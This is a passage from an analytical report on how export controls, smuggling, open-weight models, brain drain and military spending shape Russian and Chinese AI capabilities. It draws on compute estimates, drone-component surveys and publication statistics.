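The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. One unit is a trillion operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. This is far more than a university group needs and far less than a developer uses to train a frontier model. A data centre below the threshold can still serve Chinese customers. However, the rule counts linked data centres as one, and training one large model across many small, unconnected sites is impractical because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

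The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing rental into line with the existing controls on shipping. In September 2025 the bureau also extended its controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but it suspended this measure two months later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

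On 30 November, Nvidia said that cloud companies renting out its chips would have to use a tool to verify their users' identities and locations, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). The announcement came shortly before its chief executive faced Congress, so the timing was probably political. The tool could still be useful, because a chip seller can see things about its hardware that a customs officer cannot.

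### What one exaflop would buy Russia

Russia's main problem is that it has very little computing power. CSIS reports that Russia's national AI strategy aims to increase capacity from 0.073 exaflop to one exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second) by 2030.

Suppose Russia reached this target and used all of it to train a single model for 90 days. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for one another, so a reasonable assumption is that they achieve 30% of their maximum speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

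10¹⁸ × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Leading developers rarely disclose how much computing they use, so comparisons rely on outside estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). In three months, Russia's entire planned capacity for 2030 could perform about a ninth of the operations used to train GPT-4 and less than a two-hundredth of those used to train Grok 4. Matching Grok 4's total would take more than 50 years. Training the best models of late 2026 probably took even more computing.

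A run of this size could still produce a useful model. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One exaflop of computing power could do that in a little over four months. Russia would still need DeepSeek's skill, and V3 would be more than five years old by 2030.

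All these figures assume that Russia's target refers to the operations used to train AI, which typically use 16 bits or fewer. Scientific supercomputers are usually rated on 64-bit operations, which are slower. An H200 can do about 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones. If the target refers to 64-bit operations, Russia's exaflop might equal about 15 exaflops for AI, and the 90-day run would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. This would be more than was used to train GPT-4, but only about 7% of what was used to train Grok 4.

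Russia's official starting point of 0.073 exaflop seems more likely to measure 64-bit than 16-bit computing. At 16-bit, it would equal about 74 H200 chips, which is implausible for a country where both Sberbank and Yandex train language models. The figure also nearly matches the combined score of about 0.074 exaflop for the seven Russian machines on the 2022 Top500, which ranks supercomputers by a 64-bit test. That list leaves out machines whose owners didn't submit a result, so Russia's true capacity may be higher than the official figure.

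Russia is far behind even on the generous reading. The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance had received by August, a modest delivery, provide about 10 exaflops of 16-bit computing, which is two thirds of what Russia hopes to have nationally by 2030. The Russian machines also belong to different banks, universities and internet firms, which are unlikely to lend them all to one project for three months.

### Why drones escape

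A drone needs hardly any of this computing power. Its software has to run on board because of jamming, and a small aircraft cannot carry or power a data-centre chip such as the H200, which can draw 700 watts. According to CSIS, limits on size, weight and power rule out the most advanced chips. Export controls on those chips therefore do not restrict what a designer can put on a small drone.

The designer uses a product such as Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer sold for robots and cameras that is well below the performance limits in the China rules. The rules on Russia forbid its sale there, but a seller in a third country may have thousands of legitimate customers for it, so a buyer who orders 50 doesn't stand out. A buyer who orders 10,000 H200s is much easier to notice, and also needs a building, a large power supply, fast networking and technicians who can replace failed chips.

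CSIS examined the parts in Russian drones using a public database in which Ukrainian military intelligence lists foreign components from captured and wrecked weapons. By January 2026 the database held more than 5,350 components. CSIS selected the 705 drone components that could be relevant to AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors.

| Type of component | Number | Share from US-headquartered companies | Other notable sources |
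|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | About 57% | Switzerland over 20%, Netherlands about 8% |
| Memory | 122 | About 69% | |
| Sensors | 118 | About 38% | China about 16%, Japan just over 15% |

Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total. CSIS found Jetson Orin kits in a Shahed-136 and a V2U, and an older Jetson in a ZALA reconnaissance drone.

These percentages show that Russian drones contain many Western electronics, but they are weaker evidence of how many drones use AI. CSIS included every processor that could theoretically run AI, and it says that open sources cannot show exactly how much each one contributes to autonomy. The large Swiss share probably reflects STMicroelectronics, whose cheap processors are common in ordinary flight controllers. CSIS also classified parts by the nationality of the company that designed them, which may have made them in Asia and sold them to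 a distributor years earlier.

This explains an apparent conflict with Kontur, which found that 69% of 174 components in the Shahed, the Lancet and the Orlan-10 (a reconnaissance drone) were American but that 67% of supplies came through China. China makes few of the AI-relevant parts, but it is their main supply route. A policy aimed at Chinese manufacturers would miss most of these parts, while one aimed at traders in China and Hong Kong might catch most of them.

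In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small computer, in the S-71 Monochrome, a new Russian air-launched cruise missile (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026)). The agency said this "may indicate" that the missile uses AI. That caution is warranted, because the module could be matching camera images with a map, recognising targets or doing simpler processing, and which of these it does can't be determined without examining its software. The agency openly wants tighter sanctions, but the finding is unsurprising because Jetsons had already been found in Russian drones, including the type that struck Zaporizhzhia in July.

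### Smuggling and its price

Russia and China obtain restricted chips through front companies and third countries. Kontur estimates that Russia has obtained controlled chips worth about $4 billion since 2022 and that more than 6,000 companies supplied them. In 2023 about 90% of Russia's imported microelectronics passed through China. In 2024 more than $416 million worth of computer equipment and servers went to Russia through India.

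Enforcement is hard partly because there are so many suppliers, and closing one down achieves little if its owner can register another company. Sanctions also miss many of the recipients. Of the 106 Russian AI companies and institutions in Kontur's study, 38 are under no sanctions anywhere, and only nine are sanctioned by all four of the United States, the EU, Britain and Ukraine. The well-known arms makers are on every list, but many of the private developers that turned to military work during the war have not been sanctioned at all.

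Sanctioned electronics now cost Russia twice what they did before the war, and new technology arrives late. The higher price is a much greater burden for data centres than for drones. If a module cost $300 before the war and $600 now, putting one in each of the roughly 2,200 Molniya-2 drones that Russia launched in September 2025 would have cost an extra $660,000. A cluster of 100,000 H200s, the number Washington cleared for each of the big Chinese buyers, would cost about $3 billion at ordinary prices and $6 billion at double, which is more than the value of all the controlled chips, of any kind, that Kontur thinks Russia has obtained during the war.

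A network that moves modules in parcels of a few dozen can lose several parcels and keep working, but a cluster needs thousands of matching chips. If half of the shipments fail, the buyer ends up with a smaller and less useful machine.

Smuggling into China has reached a much larger scale. The research firm SemiAnalysis says, based on its data, that restricted Nvidia chips that draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, this is on the order of a million chips of the H200's generation. SemiAnalysis sells research on this market and has good contacts in it, but the total depends on assumptions about hidden trade. If the true total were half as large, China would still have several hundred times the computing power that Russia is aiming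 for on the lower reading of its target.

China can smuggle clusters, while Russia apparently can't, because Chinese internet companies have far more money and already run enormous data centres. China is also close to the factories that assemble servers and to neighbours with large data-centre industries, where a big order looks normal. Russia has less money to compete for the same diverted chips, and many of its intermediaries are in China, where they could sell to someone else.

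### Open-weight models, distillation and Huawei chips

Russia also needs fewer chips because its developers adapt open-weight models. According to CSIS, these include Llama from the American company Meta, Mistral's models from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. The developers use them to build applications for the government and the armed forces. This lets them skip the initial training, which is the most expensive step. Adapting a model to military documents might take only a few dozen chips for a few days.

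Chip controls cannot stop Russia from obtaining published model weights, because a file can cross a border without any hardware. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some model weights, but it exempted those that developers had already published, and the November 2026 rule deleted the control category for model weights. Russia still depends on what foreign companies choose to release, usually after they have something better, and the released models may contain weaknesses that Russian specialists fail to find. If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, Russia could keep the old models but would fall further behind every year.

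Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can extract abilities even from a model whose weights are secret. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model learns from solutions the stronger one has already found, so it needs much less computing than the stronger model's owner paid for.

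Chinese military researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defense systems. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject. These documents are strong evidence of the practice because the researchers wrote them, but they do not show that any military unit uses the results.

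Distillation also has limits. It transfers only the skills that the questions cover, so a model trained on answers about logistics won't have learned much about sonar. American companies would presumably refuse many explicitly military questions, and they watch for users who send a suspicious number of questions. Above all, the method needs a better model to copy, so it can narrow a lead but is a poor way to overtake, although a slightly worse model would be good enough for many military purposes.

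The third substitute is to make the chips at home. Huawei and Cambricon both make AI chips, and some PLA suppliers already use Huawei's. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), home-made chips had cornered the Chinese market by August 2026, though this does not show that customers had enough of them. Because ASML cannot sell its EUV machines to China, Chinese factories have to print fine circuits with older machines in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips.

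Russia can also try to buy from Huawei, as Sberbank's search for Chinese chips suggests, but China's own demand comes first. Russia has looked for computing it can share with other countries as well. After a 2024 summit in Kazan, the BRICS group of emerging economies launched a "Digital Cloud Corridor" for shared storage and high-performance computing. Any partner that contributed American chips to the project would risk losing its own supply.

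### Whether the controls backfire

Critics argue that the controls speed up the self-reliance they were supposed to delay. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, an investor's commentary, says that Washington may be giving Huawei and Cambricon something that subsidies never could. On this argument, a Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to struggle with an inferior chip and its immature software. Once it cannot, it buys from Huawei, its engineers fix the software, and Huawei spends the revenue on a better chip. Nvidia loses income and, eventually, the advantage of having the system that everybody knows how to use.

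Defenders of the controls reply that a lead is valuable while it lasts. Frontier models depend on how much computing power a developer has now, and a chip that Huawei may make in 2030 cannot help a company train a model in 2026. Defenders can add that China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022, so the controls cannot be the only reason it invested in one. On this view, selling more chips would give China Nvidia's products today and Huawei's later.

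Beijing's conduct in 2026 supports the defenders on this last point. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, the Chinese government restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers. Even if the critics were right that access to American chips would keep China dependent on them, Beijing was unwilling to accept that dependence. Part of the current shortage is therefore China's own choice, and American policy is not responsible for all of it.

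Chinese companies have bought smuggled chips and rented large amounts of computing abroad, despite the risk that a new rule would cut them off, which suggests that China's own chips are still not good or plentiful enough. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the remote-access rule. The count covers barely two weeks, and some of the delayed business may resume under licence. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers to do more training at home and use foreign data centres mainly to run finished models, which would increase demand for Huawei's chips.

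The gap between the best American and Chinese models was only 2.7% in March 2026, but this is weak evidence that the controls have failed. China got that close with smuggled chips, rented chips, chips it had bought earlier, a lot of talent and probably some distillation, and nobody knows how good its models would be if it had been able to buy chips freely. A better test would be to compare the total performance of the AI chips that Chinese factories produce each year with that of Nvidia's output. If the Chinese share rose quickly despite the equipment controls, the critics would have a strong case.

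There is much less evidence that sanctions have backfired in Russia. The country has been under Western sanctions since 2014, and they became much harsher in 2022. Its official policy is technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to make critical technology at home, and companies in the state group Rostec make some microchips, image sensors and infrared cameras. Yet Kontur finds that even Russian-made products depend heavily on Western microelectronics. Ukrainian military intelligence, which has examined the parts for years, agrees that Russia cannot fully replace them. Both sources are Ukrainian and favour sanctions, but Sberbank's need for foreign chips also suggests that Russia still depends on foreign technology.

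Export controls can stimulate a country's own chip industry, as critics argue, only if it has companies that can profit from the loss of a foreign competitor. China has a vast home market, electronics factories and a government willing to pay for years of losses. Russia has a small market and no modern chip factory, so closing it to Nvidia mostly sent buyers to smugglers and Chinese suppliers. Controls therefore seem to weaken a country with little industry of its own without stimulating that industry much, while in a country like China they seem to delay progress but create a stronger competitor later. The main disagreement is over how long the delay will last, which depends largely on whether China learns to make EUV machines.

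In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Russia could therefore keep using the Qwen and DeepSeek models it has already downloaded, but it might need Beijing's permission to get Chinese help building a computing cluster.

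## How war and isolation affect talent, research and investment

Export controls limit a country's hardware. Aggression, or the suspicion of it, can also drive away engineers, foreign collaborators and investors. Engineers matter most at the frontier, because few people know how to train a large model and much of what they know is unpublished. Foreign collaborators pass on some of this knowledge. Investors let a start-up hire people and buy chips years before it earns anything.

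Russia lost some talent, research and investment within weeks of invading Ukraine. China has faced restrictions more gradually. Foreign governments imposed them mainly because they suspect Chinese universities and companies of helping the country's armed forces. China's AI research has still grown.

### Who left Russia

In March 2022, a Russian industry association estimated that 50,000 to 70,000 IT workers had already left the country (Vanian, 2022, *Invading Ukraine has upended Russia’s A.I. ambitions*). The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, later said that about 100,000, or 10% of the tech workforce, left during 2022 (Dobrynin, 2025, *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI*). Many left straight after the invasion, and another wave followed the mobilisation of reservists in September.

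Johannes Wachs, a researcher in Vienna, considers estimates from industry surveys and the Russian government unreliable, as he explains in BioMed Central's *Measuring Russian Brain Drain in Real Time* (2023). For his own study, Wachs (2022), in *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, used GitHub, a website where programmers publish code and work on it together. He began with a list of developers who had made at least 100 contributions to public projects in 2019 and 2020, and whose profiles gave a location in February 2021. He then looked at the profiles of about 45,000 of them, in Russia and 12 other countries of the region, in June and November 2022. The November results were:

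| Location in February 2021 | Developers | Listed a new country | Removed or obscured location | Deleted profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 15,543 | 11.1% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| Belarus | 2,343 | 16.8% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Ukraine | 6,939 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Ten other countries | 19,808 | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Some developers would have moved anyway, so the ten other countries serve as a baseline. Subtracting their 2.8% from Russia's 11.1% leaves about 8% of Russian developers who left in excess of that baseline. If everyone who hid their location or deleted their profile had also left, the same subtraction would give 20%. The minister's figure of 10% is within this range, and he had no reason to exaggerate.

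Wachs acknowledges that some people may have left before the invasion, because his first snapshot dates from a year earlier. He also acknowledges that GitHub does not check locations. Freelancers in Moscow might claim to live in Tbilisi to keep foreign clients, which would make the 11.1% figure too high.

The developers who left Russia were more active than those who stayed. They averaged 418 contributions in 2019 and 2020, compared with 301 for those who stayed, and accounted for a fifth of Russian developers' collaborations with people abroad. Wachs also mapped which developers had worked together. Removing those who left broke up the network more than removing the same number of developers at random, which he did 1,000 times.

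Few of these developers work on AI, and the evidence about AI specialists is mostly anecdotal. Sberbank launched an image generator called Kandinsky in the summer of 2022, and many of its makers left soon afterwards. One of them joked that almost all of Russia's best specialists in the field had ended up in one rented apartment in Yerevan, Armenia, an expert close to the team told Dobrynin. T-invariant's *How Russian mathematics lost to the war* reports that about half the professors at St Petersburg State University's Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science left within a year. Anna Fedosova, a former Russian tech worker who now runs a company in Prague, estimated that 70% to 80% of the most talented AI workers had gone, according to To Vima. Her figure is a guess, and there seems to be no count to check it against.

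Information about returns is also poor. Officials said that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and had not come back. That figure excludes anyone who returned quickly, but it does not show how many did. Of more than 28,000 developers whom Wachs had located in the other countries, only 28 had moved to Russia by November 2022. Emigration is not always a complete loss to the employer, because a programmer in Yerevan may still work remotely for a Moscow company.

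The loss of AI engineers probably affects Russia's weapons less than its chatbots. Margarita Konaev, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Vanian that most of Russia's top AI engineers worked in business or academia and were generally reluctant to do military work. Those who left because they opposed the war were presumably even more reluctant.

### Research without Western partners

In March 2022 the European Commission stopped signing research contracts with Russian organisations, and in June the White House ended federal agencies' cooperation with Russian state-funded institutes, according to Orlova's *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026* (2026). In August the US Treasury sanctioned two leading technical universities, Skoltech and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had helped to found Skoltech.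 By April 2026, 55 Russian research and educational organisations were on at least one Western sanctions list.

Major publishers also stopped selling to Russian institutions. The Russian Academy of Sciences estimated that the country had lost access to 97.5% of the world's subscription scientific literature. This probably hurt AI research less than chemistry or medicine, because AI researchers post most of their papers online for free.

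The loss of contacts matters more for AI. Skoltech received 22 notices from Western partners ending their contracts in 2022. The Russian state adds to the isolation by giving scientists good reason not to travel abroad. Convictions of scientists for divulging secrets seem to have become more common since the invasion, and a Russian science journalist told Science|Business that those convicted had only done ordinary work such as presenting a paper (*Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites*).

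Papers at the handful of conferences where leading AI researchers publish would be a good measure of the damage, but the Russian counts do not form a consistent series. The Russian Ministry of Science and Higher Education's *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения* gives 111 papers at top-level conferences in 2024, against a target of 90. Skoltech (2026) says it has produced more than 300 such papers since 2020 and accounts for about a fifth of Russia's contribution. That would imply about 250 Russian papers a year, more than twice the ministry's figure, so the two must be using different lists of conferences or sharing credit between co-authors differently.

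Figures from individual institutions give a better idea of the trend. The computer science faculty of HSE University in Moscow had 17 papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2022 and 12 in 2023. Yandex Research, the internet company's laboratory, presented 17 papers at major conferences in 2023 and 15 in 2025. These falls are small, but the conferences have grown quickly, so Russia's share of papers has probably fallen further. Sanctions have not shut one university, Skoltech, out of the leading conferences.

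Broader counts cover the years on both sides of the invasion. Kotsemir (2024), in *Публикационная активность в области ИИ*, a study from HSE University, counted AI papers in Scopus, a large database of scientific publications:

| Year | Russian AI papers | Share of world total | Papers in the top quarter of journals and proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 683 | 1.38% | 54 |
| 2021 | 679 | 1.05% | 100 |
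| 2022 | 673 | 0.89% | 122 |
| 2023 | 854 | 0.82% | 89 |

Russia's share of papers fell because the world total doubled, not because Russian output collapsed, and the steepest fall came in 2021, before the invasion. The figures in the last column look more like an effect of the war. Papers in the better outlets increased until 2022 and then fell by more than a quarter, while highly cited papers fell from 13 to 7. A delay of about a year is expected, since papers published in 2022 often describe work from 2021. But the numbers are small and the decline covers a single year, and the ministry, using a different method, counted 165 papers in top-quarter journals in 2024.

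Orlova argues that isolation has seriously damaged the social sciences and humanities in Russia but has not weakened the natural and exact sciences. In her account, China provided equipment, laboratories and contracts, and by 2026 Chinese co-authors appeared on 22% of Russian papers in Scopus. But the number of Russian articles in Scopus fell by 24% compared with 2021, according to www1.ru's *Russia spends 6 times less on science than Israel* (2026), and Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) found a dramatic decrease in the productivity of Russian science using another database. Some of the decline may reflect Russians publishing in domestic journals that neither database covers.

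The turn to China also looks less impressive in absolute numbers. Russian and Chinese scientists published 3,538 joint papers in 2022 and 3,280 in 2023, although late additions were likely to raise the second figure by a few hundred, according to Science|Business' *China becomes Russia’s biggest collaborator after war decimates science ties* (2024). China's share rose because total Russian output fell. In AI, China started well behind the United States. Vanian cites Stanford figures showing that Russian researchers published 911 joint papers with Americans in 2021 and 304 with Chinese researchers. Stanford must have defined AI very broadly, since Kotsemir found only 679 Russian AI papers of any kind that year, but the three-to-one ratio is still informative.

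Orlova is therefore probably too optimistic about the sciences in general. AI research seems to have held up better than most fields, at least by number of papers.

### Investors and the Stanford ranking

Russian AI companies attracted about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, according to To Vima. Private AI investment in China was roughly 400 times as much in 2025, at $12.4 billion. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Russia, With Tokens* explains that Russian companies have lost access to foreign capital and that high interest rates make domestic capital very expensive. Sanctions also confine them to a fairly small home market, which limits how much even a successful start-up can grow.

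Venture funding understates Russian spending on AI because Sberbank and Yandex fund their own research. The national AI strategy's baseline figure for companies' annual AI spending is worth about $1.5 billion, and venture capital is only about 2% of that. A large bank can fund a chatbot, but it is less likely than a venture investor to back a few graduates with an unproven idea.

Capital and talent can leave together, as they did when Yandex split up. Most of the company's assets and 26,000 employees stayed in Russia, but about 1,300 people went to a separate AI-focused business operating from countries such as Finland and Serbia, according to the columnist Lionel Laurent. He adds that fear of further departures apparently stopped the Kremlin from nationalising Yandex outright.

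Russia's rank in Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 28th of 36 countries in November 2025, reflects all these problems. The tool combines 42 indicators in eight groups. The United States scored 78.6, China 36.95 and India 21.59 (Priyadarshini, *India Emerges as World's Third Most Competitive AI Power*, 2025). China's score was less than half the American one, although its best models are nearly as good, so the ranking is a poor guide to the quality of a country's best work. Stanford plans to update the ranking by the end of 2026 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026).

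### Weaknesses older than the war

Russia would have had trouble keeping up in AI even in peacetime. The government's 2021 study found that the country was short of staff and capital and lacked the scientific base for cutting-edge AI, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. Defense One's *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War* reports that in a government poll the same year, only about 64% of Russian AI specialists were satisfied with their working conditions.

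Researchers were already leaving Russia before the invasion. A senior scientist quoted by Laurent said that Russia had lost more than 50,000 researchers over five years, a period that began well before the invasion. The Moscow Times' *At Least 2.5K Scholars Left Russia Since Ukraine Invasion* (2024) cites an analysis of ORCID, a register in which researchers list their employers. The article reports that 30% of registered scholars moved out of Russia in 2022, against 10% a year from 2012 to 2021. These can hardly be shares of all Russian scholars, because losing 10% a year would have removed most of them within the decade. They may be shares of those who changed jobs. If so, the war roughly tripled the existing rate of emigration.

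The publication record for AI does not support the claim in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) that the isolation of Russian academics began with the seizure of Crimea in 2014. Kotsemir counts 112 Russian AI papers in 2014 and 683 in 2020, and the joint work with Americans in 2021 shows that contacts survived. Some of the growth was artificial, though. LSE (2024) found that five Russian universities published more in the 2010s mainly because of a state programme to get them into the world rankings, and that Russia's share of the world's scientific papers was already falling from 2019.

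Before the invasion, analysts at HSE University calculated that Russia could rise from 17th to 7th place in AI publications by 2025 if every country's output kept growing at its current rate. Russia ranked 25th for 2021 to 2023. The two rankings use different databases, and growth from a low base rarely lasts, so the war cannot explain the whole shortfall. The war's effects are clearest in the jump in emigration, the broken contracts and the withdrawal of foreign capital.

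### Training replacements

The Russian government plans to increase the number of AI specialists graduating each year from 3,048 in 2022 to 15,500 by 2030. According to TASS, the decree that set this target described a lack of skilled personnel and innovative research, and attributed some of the obstacles to "unfriendly" countries. The target is based on a forecast that Russia would need to train 70,000 graduates by 2030, as a deputy science minister explained in Interfax's *Russia would need 70,000 IT graduates by 2030* (2023).

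Raising the annual number of AI graduates from 3,048 to 15,500 in eight years requires growth of about 23% a year. At that rate, universities would produce about 68,000 AI graduates between 2023 and 2030. But the Labour Ministry expects a shortage of more than 400,000 IT workers by 2030, so these graduates would fill only a small part of the gap even if they all stayed in the country.

Teaching is the harder problem. A new graduate can adapt an open-weight model or maintain drone software, but learning to design a frontier model takes years of research, usually alongside someone experienced, and many of the people who could have taught this have gone. The strategy's targets, as listed by CSIS, also include 450 papers a year at top conferences by 2030, about four times the ministry's count for 2024. The graduate target seems much easier to reach, because a university can relabel a mathematics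 degree as an AI degree, whereas foreign reviewers decide which papers a conference accepts.

### China under suspicion

The United States has restricted Chinese researchers and American investment in China even though the two countries are not at war. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, whose cases included investigations of academics suspected of hiding ties to China. It ended the programme in 2022 after criticism that it cast suspicion on people because of their origins. In May 2020 President Trump barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support military-civil fusion. Since January 2025 the United States has also barred American investors from funding Chinese companies that develop AI for military use or mass surveillance, or that train very large models.

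Chinese AI research grew throughout this period. According to MacroPolo, an American think tank, the share of researchers behind the top fifth of NeurIPS papers who worked in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. Chinese authors wrote 35% of the AI papers in Kotsemir's count for 2021 to 2023. *US Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison of the BRICS countries, ranks China first or second in almost every critical area of AI research, and Russia comparatively low.

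Most of the growth must have come from younger people who trained in China or came back early in their careers, because few established researchers returned home. The Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working in the United States in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 were still there. American restrictions may have kept some of these younger people in China, though better jobs there would have had the same effect.

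The Chinese government also restricts travel by AI researchers. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or be detained there. Other reports said that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand over their passports. These restrictions protect secrets, but they also reduce the informal contact through which research ideas spread. They could eventually make talented people reluctant to join a leading laboratory or return to China.

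### Why Russia lost more

Losing academics hurts Russia more than China partly because Russia has a much smaller AI research community. From 2021 to 2023, Chinese authors published about 85,000 AI papers and Russian authors about 2,200. When a faculty in St Petersburg loses half its professors, Russia has few others like it, whereas China could lose several such faculties and still have plenty of people to teach.

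Wealth also helps China by giving researchers a reason to stay. A Chinese graduate who cannot get an American visa can find a well-paid job at Alibaba or DeepSeek, with far more computing power than any Russian employer can offer. Restrictions on China also arrived one at a time over several years, and most ordinary collaboration remained legal, so universities and companies could adjust. Russia faced sanctions, broken partnerships and the departure of foreign companies almost all at once.

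War has its greatest effect on emigration. The share of Russian developers listing a new country rose from 7.4% in June 2022 to 11.1% in November, after the mobilisation, although some may have been slow to update their profiles. Chinese engineers have not faced a draft. People also leave for reasons other than war. Belarus did not send its army into Ukraine, yet it lost a larger share of its developers than Russia did, probably in part because of the crackdown on protests in 2020. Ukraine, which was under attack, lost far fewer, but it forbade most men of fighting age to leave.

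Iran's record suggests that sanctions alone do not prevent a country from doing AI research that others use. Iran is poorer than Russia and had been under heavy sanctions for much longer, but it published slightly more AI papers from 2021 to 2023. Other researchers cited the Iranian papers an average of 10.1 times each, against 3.8 for the Russian papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and the papers predate Iran's wars of 2025 and 2026.

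The most likely explanation is that the war and repression drove Russians out, and Russia's small, poorly funded AI sector struggled to replace them. China has not had a similar shock, and its AI sector is larger and better funded. Its record so far is weak evidence of how it would cope if it attacked Taiwan, because restrictions that built up over years might be followed by a complete break within weeks. China would still have its universities and domestic investors, but many of its best researchers live in the United States and would have to decide whether they could ever return.

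## Whether military demand strengthens or drains civilian AI

A government that has lost foreign investors and engineers can still spend its own money, and a government at war spends much of it on weapons. This spending can help civilian AI, because armed forces can pay for research that no company would fund alone, promise to buy the result, and supply data that nobody else has. But armed forces can also take engineers and chips that civilian firms need, keep what those engineers learn secret, and order systems so specialised that nobody else wants them.

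Military demand can strengthen and drain civilian AI at the same time, even in one company, so only measurement can show which effect is larger. Economists have mostly measured the effects of defence spending in rich democracies.

### Defence research and private research

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied how public research spending affects private research spending, using data on 26 industries over 23 years in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Simply comparing the two would be misleading, because governments may favour industries that are already doing well or try to rescue struggling ones. They therefore used changes in national defence research budgets, which depend largely on wars, elections and terrorist attacks. When such a budget rises, aerospace gets far more of the money than textiles, so comparing industries like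 these helps isolate the effect of public money.

When government-funded research in an industry, including but not limited to defence, rose by 10%, companies' own research spending there rose by about 5% the following year, with a wide margin of error of roughly 1% to 9%. Moretti and colleagues estimate that private research in France would rise by 10.3% if the country raised its defence research to the American share of GDP, which would roughly double it. Among individual French firms, a 10% increase in subsidies raised a firm's own research by only 1.2%, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

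Public funding can increase private research by paying for a laboratory that also serves civilian projects, by producing knowledge that other firms use, or by helping firms that cannot borrow. It would reduce private research if the number of engineers were fixed, because the state would bid them away from private projects. In the OECD data, public funding was associated with a larger rise in the number of research workers than in their pay, which suggests that industries could recruit more of them, perhaps from abroad.

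The study's sample does not include Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. Russia has lost many engineers and would struggle to attract foreign ones, so military projects there are more likely to take staff from civilian projects. But Russian firms find it hard to borrow, which makes public money more useful to them. The study can't show which effect is stronger in Russia. It also found that public research in one country raised private research in the same industry elsewhere. An isolated country presumably benefits less from this.

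In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined how the American economy responded to changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies between 1948 and 2021. Extra civilian research raised business productivity 8 to 15 years later, with an estimated return of 140% to 210%. They found little evidence that extra defence research produced a lasting productivity gain within 15 years. Private research rose after an increase in the defence budget but later fell back.

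These results conflict less than they seem to. Moretti and colleagues looked mainly at what companies spent a year later, and the productivity gain they found was small. By their estimate, the one-third increase in American defence research after the attacks of September 2001 added only 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that secrecy limits how far military research spreads, and that most of the extra defence money goes on developing particular products, with less for basic research. They acknowledge that the benefits may take more than 15 years to appear, and their estimates for defence are too imprecise to rule out a large benefit.

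How a military words its orders also affects what it gets. The US Air Force ran two kinds of competition for small firms at the same time. In "conventional" competitions it specified the product, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft, while in "open" ones firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, since these should otherwise be similar. Winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by 12 percentage points, its chance of getting a patent by 8.9 and its chance of getting a later contract through which the military could adopt its technology by 11.4. Winning a conventional competition had no positive effect on any of these and only made the firm more likely to win another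 award from the same small-business programme.

Most of the PLA's published requests seem closer to the conventional kind, while Russia's garage workshops were closer to the open kind. But the American result may not apply to Russia. An open award helps an American start-up partly by showing investors that a big customer is interested, and there are few private investors a Russian firm with a promising drone could attract.

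### Chinese police contracts

The state can also give an AI firm data. Chinese police cameras record enormous numbers of faces, which a facial-recognition program needs for training. A company that works for the police gets access to this video and may reuse it, or the program trained on it, in a product that tracks customers around a shop.

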